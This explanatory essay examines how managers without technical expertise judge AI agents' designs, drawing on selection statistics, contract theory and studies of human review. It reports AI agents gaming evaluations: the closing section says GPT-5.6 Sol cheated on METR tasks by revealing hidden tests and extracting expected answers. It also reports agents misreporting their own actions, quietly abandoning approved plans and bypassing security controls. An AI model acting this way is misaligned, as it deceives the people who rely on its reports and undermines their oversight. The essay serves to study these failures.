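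At r = 0, the manager's selection is no better or worse than picking a proposal at random, and she has about a 16 percent chance of getting one more than a standard deviation below average. At r = 0.5, selection helps, but an expert who could see hidden quality and chose the best of ten would get 1.54 on average, twice as much as the manager.

The positive case is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to choose. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, so the team does better than if it drafted at random, but it misses better players who are slightly shorter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) analyzes the simplest version, in which the measure equals true quality plus independent noise. The real share of an apparent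 advantage is then Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where Var(X) is the variance of true quality and Var(Z) is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. Under these assumptions, choosing a higher score always helps somewhat.

A bell curve may understate the risk, however, because it makes extreme cases very rare. Most proposals for the portal might differ in price for ordinary reasons, while an occasional one is extremely cheap because it has no backups or access rules. Choosing the lowest price would select that one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines what happens when the gap between the measure and the goal follows a power law, a distribution with many more extreme values. Its calculations suggest that even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting a top fraction smaller than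 about 14 percent can be counterproductive, and picking one proposal out of ten selects only the top 10 percent.

### What is known about price and quality

Nobody seems to have measured r for the price and hidden quality of designs that AI agents propose. The closest large body of evidence on choosing by price concerns human programmers. Jørgensen's 2013 study, *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, analysed bids on vWorker, an online marketplace where clients hired programmers for mostly small projects. Of the 111,487 projects with more than one bidder and a price of at least $100, 28 percent failed.

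The correlation between the size of a bid and the bidder's skill, judged by previous clients' ratings and past failures, was 0.0, so cheap bidders were no worse on average than expensive ones. But clients who focused on price still tended to pick weaker providers than other clients did, because they gave less weight to skill. Jørgensen found a failure rate of 22 percent for projects whose providers had track records typical of those chosen by the least price-focused clients, and 30 percent for those typical of the most price-focused. This fits the case of r = 0, in which clients who choose by price get average quality but miss the benefit of choosing by quality.

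Low bids also went with more failures when skill was the same. Choosing a bid 25 percent below the average raised the odds of failure by about 9 percent. Jørgensen attributes this to the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder is often the one who has underestimated the work most. If estimates are right on average and follow a normal distribution, the expected overrun of the chosen bid is:

(1 − ρ × σₐ/σₑ) × (1 − w)

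Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, σₐ/σₑ is the ratio of the standard deviation of actual effort to that of the estimates, and w is the chosen estimate as a fraction of the average estimate. Suppose the average estimate is 1,000 hours and the client picks a bid based on 500 hours. If the correlation is 0.6 and the estimates have twice the standard deviation of actual effort, the expected overrun is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent of the average estimate. The job would take about 850 hours instead of 500.

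A human provider who has bid too low may cut quality to avoid a loss. An AI agent has no such loss to avoid, so this may not apply to the portal. But a manager who picks the lowest of several uncertain estimates should still expect it to be too low, so even the criteria she can see, time and cost, become less reliable when she chooses by them.

The vWorker data are observational. Clients who focus on price might also be worse at managing projects, although the results changed little when Jørgensen accounted for each client's record of failures. Ratings are a rough measure of quality because most clients gave the top score and probably could not assess everything they had bought.

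*Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) compared the hidden qualities of AI-written code with whether the code works. Whether code works is closer to what a demonstration reveals than to price. Four language models each solved 85 small tasks in the programming language C#. Across the 340 solutions, the correlation between passing the tests and a composite quality score was 0.075. At that correlation, choosing the best-looking of ten proposals would raise expected hidden quality by only 0.12 standard deviations.

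That figure is a weak basis for conclusions about the portal. The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most solutions passed every test, so the test results varied too little to correlate with much. Test results also made up a fifth of the quality score. But *PreMaQ* (2026) points in the same direction. For most of its tasks, at least two of the four models wrote working code, and the working versions differed substantially in maintainability. Neither a model's size nor the correctness of its code showed which model wrote the most maintainable code.

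Hidden qualities can also conflict, and a single score conceals the conflict. In the C# experiment, Claude's code had the simplest structure of the four, but on one task it ran about 2,500 times slower than the next slowest solution. A manager could therefore get a design that is easy to change but cannot handle many customers.

### Rewards for what the manager can measure

The selection formula takes the proposals as given, but a builder who knows how the manager chooses may change what he proposes. Economists studied this problem in people long before anyone used AI agents. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain, among other things, why homeowners rarely offer contractors a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive.

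In their model, a contractor divides his time between work the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and work she cannot, such as attending to detail or giving helpful advice. An hour of either takes the same effort. He will work a certain number of hours without extra pay and divide them however she asks. She pays him a fixed sum plus a bonus that depends on measured performance. The job is worth nothing to her if he completely neglects the unmeasured part.

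Suppose she offers a bonus for finishing on time. He now earns money for each hour he spends on speed but nothing for an hour spent on detail, which takes the same effort. He therefore spends all his hours on speed, and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed would make him neglect it and work less overall. With no bonus, he divides his hours as she asks. The best contract of this form is a fixed wage, even if he does not mind financial risk.

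The result is this extreme because hours on one task easily replace hours on the other, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. The more general conclusion is that incentives for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that contracts for commercial buildings often do reward timely completion. They suggest that these buyers can specify and monitor quality because the work is more standardised.

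An AI agent does not work for a bonus, but the reward function that scores its behaviour during training can be incomplete in the same way as a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the two and argues that both usually leave out things that matter. The people who write them may overlook something, decide that covering every case would cost too much, or leave out a condition because nobody could verify it. An AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, but a conflict can arise whenever the reward differs from what the designer wants.

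The manager's request is incomplete for similar reasons. Even if she added "the portal must be secure", she could not check whether the design met that condition.

With human contractors, law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200. The contract does not mention rotten peas, but neither party would expect the buyer to pay for them. An engineer building the portal might similarly assume that customers must not see each other's bookings. An agent has to infer such terms from the request and its training.

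Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument directly to AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the person wanted. They assume that a task has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. An agent then behaves as if it gave each quality the following weight:

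- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it leaves out

In these formulas, w is how much the quality matters to the person, and r is how much the evaluation rewards it (not the correlation from the selection formula). λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation, rather than the person's actual aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Whenever λ is above zero, uncovered qualities lose weight relative to covered ones. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts no more effort into the uncovered qualities than the person would want, and usually less. They also prove that the overall result is worse than the best one possible with the same effort.

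Suppose the portal's visible and hidden qualities matter equally, the evaluation gives the visible ones their proper weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The agent spends half its effort on each when λ = 0. The share spent on hidden qualities falls to 39 percent at λ = 0.2, 20 percent at λ = 0.5 and 1 percent at λ = 0.9.

The proof does not show how serious the problem is in practice. Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption that evaluation adds weight only to what it covers, so the important question is how large λ is. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no experiments.

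They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 5 tools give at least 15 qualities to evaluate and 20 tools give at least 210. A manager with two visible criteria would cover at most 13 percent of the qualities with 5 tools and 1 percent with 20. But these percentages count every quality equally, and many of the 210 might hardly affect the portal.

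### Repeated requests for a cheaper and faster design

Suppose the manager keeps asking the agent to make the design cheaper and faster, instead of just choosing from a list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system keeps improving some of the attributes a person values and ignores the rest. In its model, the person values L attributes, but the objective she gives the system includes only J of them. More of any attribute is always better for her, but increasing an attribute uses limited resources, so the system cannot increase everything forever. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

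Their first theorem states that if the process settles, every unnamed attribute ends up at its minimum. If an unnamed attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named one. That would improve the objective, so the process could not have settled.

Gains in other attributes might still make up for a low value in one. The second theorem gives the conditions under which they don't, and the person's overall utility eventually falls below any given level. One condition is that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the result either impossible or too bad to be worth it. The other is that at least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough for this to happen.

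Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but its objective includes only the first two. Overall value rises at first, then falls.

Their arithmetic can also describe the portal. The portal gets a score of zero or more for each of low price, speed, security and maintainability. Its value is the sum of the four scores, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. A slow, expensive but very solid design might score 2 each for price and speed and about 6.8 each for security and maintainability, for a total of 17.6. As the agent shifts resources towards price and speed, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. Some pressure on cost and time therefore helps. If the manager keeps pushing, security and maintainability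 fall to zero, price and speed reach 7.1 each, and the total drops to 14.1.

The theorems describe what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely. A manager who asks once for a lower price may stop well before the changes become harmful, or even while they are still improving the design. But she cannot tell when she has passed the best point, because price and delivery time keep improving after it.

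One remedy in the paper is for the system to hold the unnamed attributes constant, so that any gain in the named ones is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Another remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly and name whatever matters most at that point. But the person in the model can observe the current state of every attribute. The portal's manager sees only two, so she would not know when to switch from price to security.

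### When the argument weakens

An agent that pursues quality unasked has a small λ in Wang and Huang's model, so a narrow evaluation would do little harm to its designs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage also depends on the contractor being willing to do some careful work without a bonus. This suggests that a manager should not press a conscientious agent too hard on price.

A manager can still choose the wrong design when the agent means well. An honest agent might offer both A and B because they represent a real trade-off, and might describe A's weaknesses accurately. A manager who cannot weigh those weaknesses against $30,000 could still choose A. To prevent that, the agent would have to leave A out or explain its risks in a way she could use.

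Minimum standards limit the damage more directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem applies only if some unnamed attribute can fall far enough, and a standard can prevent that. In the portal example, the agent lowers security and maintainability only to the minimum and uses the remaining resources to improve price and speed.

| Minimum score for security and maintainability | Resulting score for price and speed | Total value |
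|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

A minimum of 4 recovers nearly all of the lost value, so the standard does not need to be perfect. Someone with expertise has to set it, but the manager does not have to write it into each request. Deng and colleagues found that strengthening the security of the harness, the software that surrounds a model and controls how it works, was one of the most effective ways to reduce vulnerabilities. Someone must also be able to check designs against the standard. A company rule against designs with more than a 10 percent chance of a breach would exclude A only if someone could tell that A's chance was 30 percent.

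The argument would fail if good designs were usually quick and cheap too, as they sometimes are. The more maintainable portal, with one shared access rule instead of twelve copies, also needs less code. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, since the best bonus for the measured task goes up if work on it makes the unmeasured one easier. Automatic tests could have this effect on the portal, since they help the agent finish sooner and make later changes safer.

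The evidence on whether faster development lowers quality is mixed. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 practitioner sources such as people's own accounts of building software, found a trade-off between speed and quality, particularly for people without software experience. They got usable applications quickly but often skipped testing or left it to the AI. These accounts do not measure how quality varies among competing designs. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) used Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to specify, design, write and test new versions of existing programs. The work went quickly, and the new versions failed less often than the human-written ones from standard repositories. But the researchers followed a workflow based on best practices, which a manager from outside the field would not know to ask for.

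Jørgensen describes a similar contrast in his earlier work with human programmers. Among experienced developers estimating the same maintenance tasks, those who gave lower estimates tended to be more skilled. In an outsourcing market where skill varied more, lower bidders tended to have less experience with similar projects. A low price can therefore come from a skilled builder with a simple solution or from an inexperienced one who has overlooked part of the work, and the manager can't tell which from the price alone.

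## How people review agent work in a field they do not know

A manager who no longer trusts price as a guide to quality can try to judge the agent's work directly. The 20 professionals in the study by Ma and colleagues had to judge an agent's data analysis. They all used the same agent on the same task, but some knew the field much better than others.

### A prediction task with a hidden error

The participants were five designers, five product managers, five software engineers and five data scientists at one large technology company. They had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. They presented it as a notebook, a document that combines code, its results and written explanations. The task came from a test for data scientist job applicants, who had several days and could not use AI. Participants had 30 minutes and GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, running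 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The data described employees' working habits, such as weekly hours of meetings and email, but did not record which employees had left. Training a predictive model normally requires past cases with known outcomes. Participants therefore had to construct a stand-in for the missing outcome, called a proxy label, and work out what they could conclude from a model trained on it. The written brief stated that the outcome was missing and that dealing with the gap was part of the task.

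When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it made an error that data scientists call label leakage. It used employees' working habits to decide which of them to label as having left, then trained a model to predict those labels from the same habits. For example, an agent might label everyone with more than 30 hours of meetings a week as a leaver. A model that receives meeting hours can learn the 30-hour rule and identify the "leavers" almost perfectly. It would score just as well if all of them still worked there, because the calculation uses no information about real departures.

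The flawed models typically scored about 90 percent or higher on accuracy. The prototype was supposed to help the company decide whether to invest in the product, so a meaningless score could have led to an expensive mistake. To find the error, a reviewer had to compare the variables that defined the label with those the model used, or become suspicious of the high accuracy and trace its source, because running the notebook would not reveal the problem.

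### Complete notebooks and valid notebooks

Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and twelve novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science. The experts were all five of the study's data scientists, plus two product managers and one engineer. Many of the novices were senior in their own professions, so they are reasonably similar to the manager of the booking portal.

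Two researchers with data science expertise graded the notebooks on completeness and validity. Completeness measured whether a notebook contained the four parts the brief asked for. Validity measured whether the analysis handled the missing label properly, built a sensible substitute, avoided label leakage and tested the model fairly. The researchers also asked participants five questions about their work, such as which variables their model used.

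| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a fully working program with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain which variables their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained a model with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were 14.6 percent more complete on average, so a manager comparing the notebooks by completeness would have tended to prefer the novices' work. The difference in validity is weak evidence because the researchers could grade only 17 notebooks for it, but the gap in understanding is larger.

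Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 trained one with the leakage error, and none of them noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it. Two novices' models did not have the error, but neither novice showed any awareness of it.

Participants who understood their work better tended to complete less of it. The seven who understood it best had notebooks that were 30.4 percent complete on average, compared with 76.1 percent for the other eleven whose understanding the researchers could score. Two novice designers handed in fully complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. A data scientist got a perfect score on understanding and completed 12.5 percent of the notebook.

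The time limit probably explains part of this trade-off. The data scientist could have finished with another few hours, but it is less clear that more time would have helped the novices find the error. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent about concepts, built almost nothing and could not recall the specifics afterwards.

### Why expertise was not enough

Four of the six experts who trained a model made the same error as the novices, and three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. The experts averaged 51 percent, but their scores included some of the best and worst in the study.

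The low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One data scientist split the task among three subagents, which are agents directed by another agent. He chose not to look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. He said this was how he usually worked: "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

Ma and colleagues sorted the participants by how they reviewed the agent's work. The most common approach was surface review, checking that the work looks complete and runs without testing the reasoning or evidence behind it. In the most demanding approach, which the researchers call critical guidance, participants challenged the agent's method and told it what to change. The table omits one participant, who refused to let the agent build anything.

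| Approach to review | Participants | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface review | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asking the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
| Critical guidance | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

Only experts gave critical guidance, and only half of them did. Expertise seems to have made a better kind of review possible without ensuring that people did it. Similarly, in the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, even the advanced programmers failed to fix about 43 percent of the hidden defects.

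Participants who stayed more involved tended to understand more, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that ranking people by involvement and by understanding gives the same order). People who already understand a field may find it easier to stay involved because they have something to contribute, so this correlation does not prove that involvement produces understanding.

### Confidence and self-reported involvement

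Before the task, participants rated how much they trusted AI with data science and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted it more were more confident in the result afterwards (rank correlation 0.68) and rated their own success higher, but their notebooks were not detectably more complete or valid. Experts in this sample tended to trust the agent more than novices did, and only one expert had low trust, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of trust and expertise.

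Distrusting the agent could also make the work unpleasant. The participant least comfortable delegating, a novice designer, produced a notebook that was 63 percent complete. She rated her confidence, success and understanding at 1 out of 5, and her doubts were more justified than some other participants' confidence.

Novices also overstated how involved they were. Before the session, participants rated their involvement on a five-level scale, from an agent working alone to a person leading throughout. The researchers then rated what they saw on the same scale. On average, novices had rated themselves 1.08 levels too high, while experts were almost accurate. Seven of the twelve novices overstated their involvement and none understated it.

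One novice designer rated himself at level 4, but the researchers rated him at level 2. He sent the agent only two messages during the session. In the first, he gave it the whole brief and asked for a plan, and in the second, he asked whether the prototype met all the requirements.

The comparison is imperfect because participants had rated how they usually work, and they may be more involved in tasks they know. Even so, only four of the 20 changed their rating when the researchers asked again after the session.

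A larger survey raises similar doubts about self-assessment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 percent believed they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees had described their understanding as partial or absent. The two groups contained different people, and the survey did not test anyone's understanding. But a company that asks its managers whether they properly reviewed an agent's design could get sincere but wrong answers.

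### Reading carefully and asking the agent to check

In the prediction task, two designers read much of the agent's output closely, one of them line by line, but both ended with a validity score of 38 percent. One of the two, the designer who trusted the agent least, said she could not "really pick out issues" but would "keep reading."

Others asked agents to check the work. The designer who sent two messages did so in his second, and an engineer had several agents criticise one another's work. Both produced complete notebooks that still contained the leakage error. The designer's question partly explains why, since a notebook can contain every part the brief requires and still rest on a circular calculation.

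The researchers had a related problem when they used an AI model to help with grading. They gave it a scoring guide that covered label leakage, but when they checked all 160 scores it proposed, they corrected 15, mostly because the model had missed leakage.

Participants then reviewed a different flawed analysis without using AI. It covered employees' use of an AI tool, and 70 percent of participants noticed that it wrongly excluded people who did not use the tool. The analysis also reported correlations of practically zero, such as −0.005, but its text discussed what a negative relationship would mean. None of the 20 participants noticed the mismatch.

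More than half of the participants caught most of the flaws that were plain from the text, but almost nobody caught flaws that required comparing a claim with the evidence for it. Similarly, the summary of the booking portal's design might state that customers can see only their own bookings, while the access rules twenty pages later allow more. A manager could read both pages carefully and still miss the contradiction if she did not know that the access rules determine whether the summary is true.

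Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They studied 20 people from one company and relied on participants' own reports of their expertise. The task involved data analysis rather than software architecture, and a newer model might not make the same error. A manager approving a portal can also take longer than 30 minutes. The study is most useful for showing how people review work they do not understand, and its percentages are unlikely to apply in other settings.

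### Shortcuts among experienced developers

People who review software professionally use some of the same shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

These developers often planned the work with the agent, rarely watched it run, and concentrated on reviewing the result. They found the review difficult because they had not written the code. One spent a long time just trying to change a font size. Each correction also created more work, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program while fixing the problem.

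Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that the developers used to keep up:

- **Trust the plan.** Several developers judged the result by the quality of the plan they had agreed with the agent. This works only if the agent follows the plan.
- **Trust the tests.** When the code passed its tests, developers took this as proof that it was correct. One found test results much easier to review than the code itself.
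- **Skim for problems.** Developers glanced over summaries, diagrams and the names of functions, expecting serious problems to stand out.
- **Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory.** Developers deferred to the agent when they did not know a field or tool well enough to judge its choices.

One participant who deferred to the agent had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code looked reasonable to them. They said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

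The developers took these shortcuts only in some of their work. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on them to explain exactly how it worked. Another let agents work freely on prototypes for demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work agents produce, rather than laziness.

The interviews do not show how often the shortcuts fail, because the researchers did not inspect the code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, and the tasks they delegated were fairly small.

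Relying on tests is especially risky when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an essay on the neglect of users in coding-agent research, that such tests are not independent evidence. If the agent misunderstands who may see a booking, it can build the wrong rule and then write a test that confirms the rule. The user has to check whether the tests match her intentions, which can be as hard as checking the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues also cite a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which less experienced developers reported the greatest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing agents' work.

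### Substitutes for judgement

In both studies, people who could not or did not judge the work directly relied on something easier to judge. The table lists these substitutes, each with a question about the booking portal that it does not answer.

| Substitute | Examples from the two studies | Question about the portal |
|---|---|---|
| The work looks finished | Nine participants in the prediction task did only a surface review; developers skimmed code and summaries | Does the server check whose booking it is sending? |
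| The plan looks sensible | Developers judged the result by the plan | Did the agent build what the plan describes? |
| The scores are good | Eleven participants missed the error behind their models' results; developers treated passing tests as proof | Did any test try to open another customer's booking? |
| Nothing looks wrong on reading | A designer kept reading without being able to pick out problems; a developer approved code in a language they had just learned | Is a necessary rule missing? |
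| An agent approves | A designer asked the agent to check its own work; a developer had more confidence when two agents agreed | Did both agents make the same assumption? |
| The agent seems to know more | A designer let the agent decide what he could not; a developer trusted its use of an unfamiliar code library | Does the choice suit this company? |

Substitutes like these can seem reliable because they often lead to the right decision. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how well a person can verify an agent's work by the expected agreement between her verdict and the correct one. If each verdict is either right or wrong, this is the share of outputs she judges correctly.

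By this measure, a manager who approves everything can do very well. If 90 of 100 designs are acceptable and she approves them all, she is right 90 percent of the time but catches none of the bad ones. An engineer who catches 8 of the 10 bad designs but wrongly rejects 10 good ones is right only 88 percent of the time. In the earlier example, approving a bad design costs $83,000 and rejecting a good one costs $30,000. At those rates, the manager's mistakes cost $830,000 and the engineer's cost $466,000. A company assessing its reviewers therefore has to measure separately how many bad designs they stop.

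Using the finished software is a better check than looking at a summary, but it can mislead, as the portal demonstration did. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI systems by having each build four small web applications and then change them in stages. It found 23 different failures, and in many cases the application still appeared to work.

One application assigned speakers to slots in a workshop schedule. An early instruction limited each speaker to one slot. After a later request to allow several speakers in the same slot, all three systems dropped the one-slot limit. In an image gallery, the systems saved a user's favourites by position instead of by image, so the favourites could refer to different images after the user reloaded the page.

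A manager could find both failures without reading any code, by trying to book the same speaker twice and by reloading the gallery. People without technical training can therefore usefully check behaviour they can see, but they still have to think of retesting an old rule after an unrelated change.

### Reviewers who expect mistakes

People might miss errors because they assume the AI is right or because they have little reason to look closely. Virk and Liu (2025) tried to rule out both explanations in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses of marketing data.

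Every analysis carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants first had to describe the AI's method in their own words. They earned $8 for taking part, and the three best performers received another $6. They saw explanations in ordinary language instead of code, and the researchers had checked that these were accurate and complete.

Participants still did not catch any of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. They did find some real problems, including technical ones, but they were better at noticing errors in what was written than at noticing what was missing.

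Some of the problems they missed were in their own field. One analysis of sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most of the marketing and sales professionals did not object. None of them noticed that another analysis, meant to find ways to increase sales, considered only past values and so could never recommend spending more on advertising than the company had spent before.

The portal's manager could make the same kind of mistake. She knows that receptionists at one branch have no reason to see another branch's customers, but she may not think of this when she reads a technical description of databases and user roles, especially if the description doesn't mention limiting access by branch.

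Virk and Liu then tested whether a clearer presentation would help by recruiting 18 more people and dividing the explanations into separate steps. Noticeably more people caught only one of the flaws. In that case, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. With separate steps, 8 of 9 people noticed this, compared with 5 of 10 in the first survey. In groups this small, a gap that large would occur about one time in seven even if the layout had no effect.

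Listing two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions had mixed results. Only 4 of 9 people caught the pricing flaw when they also saw alternatives, perhaps because the extra technical detail distracted them. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Most of those flaws were unrelated to the alternatives, so the list may have encouraged people to think more critically in general. The study used Llama 3.1, an older model, but people would still struggle to assess a method even if a newer model made fewer mistakes.

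A larger experiment suggests that asking people to approve individual actions does not solve the problem either. As Salerno and colleagues recount, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved actions one at a time, some had an AI model review them, and others wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped less overreach (actions beyond the agent's proper limits) than either alternative. This group had set most of their rules to ask for their approval when an action came up, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

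Better records of an agent's work can help people follow it. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays an agent's steps and how they connect as a diagram. In a controlled study, people who used the diagram understood the agent's work and diagnosed errors better than people who used ordinary text logs. In the prediction task, such a diagram could have shown that the agent used meeting hours both to define the leavers and to predict them, but a novice would still have needed to know why that made the accuracy meaningless.

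## How the agent's own reports shape the manager's judgement

The portal's manager cannot assess the design itself, so she mostly judges what the agent writes about it. The novices who did only a surface review could at least run a notebook. If the agent's description of the portal doesn't mention who can read the bookings, nothing prompts her to ask.

The agent may leave out a trade-off because the manager didn't ask about it, claim more than it has tested, agree with whatever she already prefers, or argue harder when she questions the design. These problems are separate, so an agent could report its tests accurately and still omit the most important weakness. Always giving way to her objections doesn't make an agent more reliable than never giving way.

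### The same proposal written twice

Suppose the agent recommends design A from the earlier example and describes it in one line:

> Online booking portal, design A. Delivery in 6 weeks. Price $40,000.

It could also describe the same design like this:

> Design A for the online booking portal would take 6 weeks to deliver and cost $40,000. The portal should work well for about 200 people at once. With many more, pages would load slowly, and a rebuild to fix that would cost about $90,000. The design is meant to limit customers to their own bookings. All receptionists can read the names, phone numbers and appointments of customers at every branch. Tests of a trial version covered booking, moving and cancelling an appointment, with 20 simulated users. Nobody has tested it with 200 users or tried to open one customer's booking while signed in as another. I recommend having a web security engineer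 who did not work on this design check the access rules before you approve it.

The longer version presents two technical properties as questions about the company, which the manager can answer. She may know that 3,000 customers will try to book on the morning December appointments open, so a limit of 200 is probably too low. She also knows that receptionists have no reason to read other branches' records. She can send the design back for both reasons without learning how a database works. She also learns from the last two paragraphs what evidence is missing and who could provide it.

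She still can't tell whether the limit of 200 is right, and she might have approved the design if the agent had written 2,000. The longer proposal therefore helps only if it is accurate. The list of missing tests is useful partly because it shows her where not to rely on the agent's word.

The most useful sentences connect a fact about the design with its consequences for the company. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, tested a similar combination on 104 university students learning Quarto!, a board game. Trained explainers focused on how the game is built (its pieces, board and rules), on what matters in playing it (such as strategy and tactics), or on how the two connect. Students who heard the connected explanation were better at applying what they had learned but scored no higher on knowledge of the game. The improvement in applying it was small, accounting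 for about 4.5 percent of the variation in scores, and a board game is much simpler than a booking system.

Terfloth and colleagues also describe a study by Register and Ko, in which people gained more from an explanation of machine learning when it used data that meant something to them personally. By analogy, a proposal that mentions the company's receptionists may help the manager more than one that mentions "users with elevated roles". However, explaining what something is for can make people feel they understand it, and that understanding is superficial without some grasp of how the thing works. A plainly written proposal could therefore make the manager more confident than she should be.

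### Trade-offs that nobody asked about

An agent that gives only the delivery time and price has answered the manager's question. The incentives to neglect qualities the manager can't see could plausibly affect the agent's reports too, since the manager cannot reward a useful warning about security.

Users complain about changes that agents fail to mention. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent handled delegated work in a way the user had not expected. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. In 11.5 percent of the failures, the agent had departed from the expected course of the work, for example from a plan the user had approved. One user reported that the agent did so quietly. If the portal's agent dropped a rule about branches after the manager had approved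 it, she would probably find out only if the agent told her.

The researchers then showed 73 experienced users of AI agents written examples of the failures. Each person rated five categories for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The categories people considered more serious tended to be the ones they thought would be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated bypassing security controls, taking consequential steps without asking and misreporting completed work as both serious and hard to notice. The survey did not test whether people would notice these failures in practice.

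People also forget such failures. Before seeing the examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific case in which an agent had failed them in this way. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who later read an example recognised it from experience. A company that simply asks its managers whether an agent's reports have ever misled them will probably underestimate how many have been misled.

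Models' reports on their own work show signs of improvement. AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. These reductions concern the model's reporting in general. Unrequested trade-offs in a design are harder to score, because someone has to decide which of the design's many weaknesses the reader would have wanted to know about.

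### Claims that go beyond the testing

In another 10.3 percent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that the agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had. The same would happen in the portal if the agent reported adding the access check to all twelve booking pages but had added it to only eleven.

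A claim about testing can also be literally true but misleading. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR tests models on more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

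GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In some attempts, it submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
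|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these estimates a robust measure of the model's ability. The range shows how much a result can depend on whether someone checks how the model got it. The portal's manager sees only that the tests passed, so she would unknowingly count a cheating attempt as a success.

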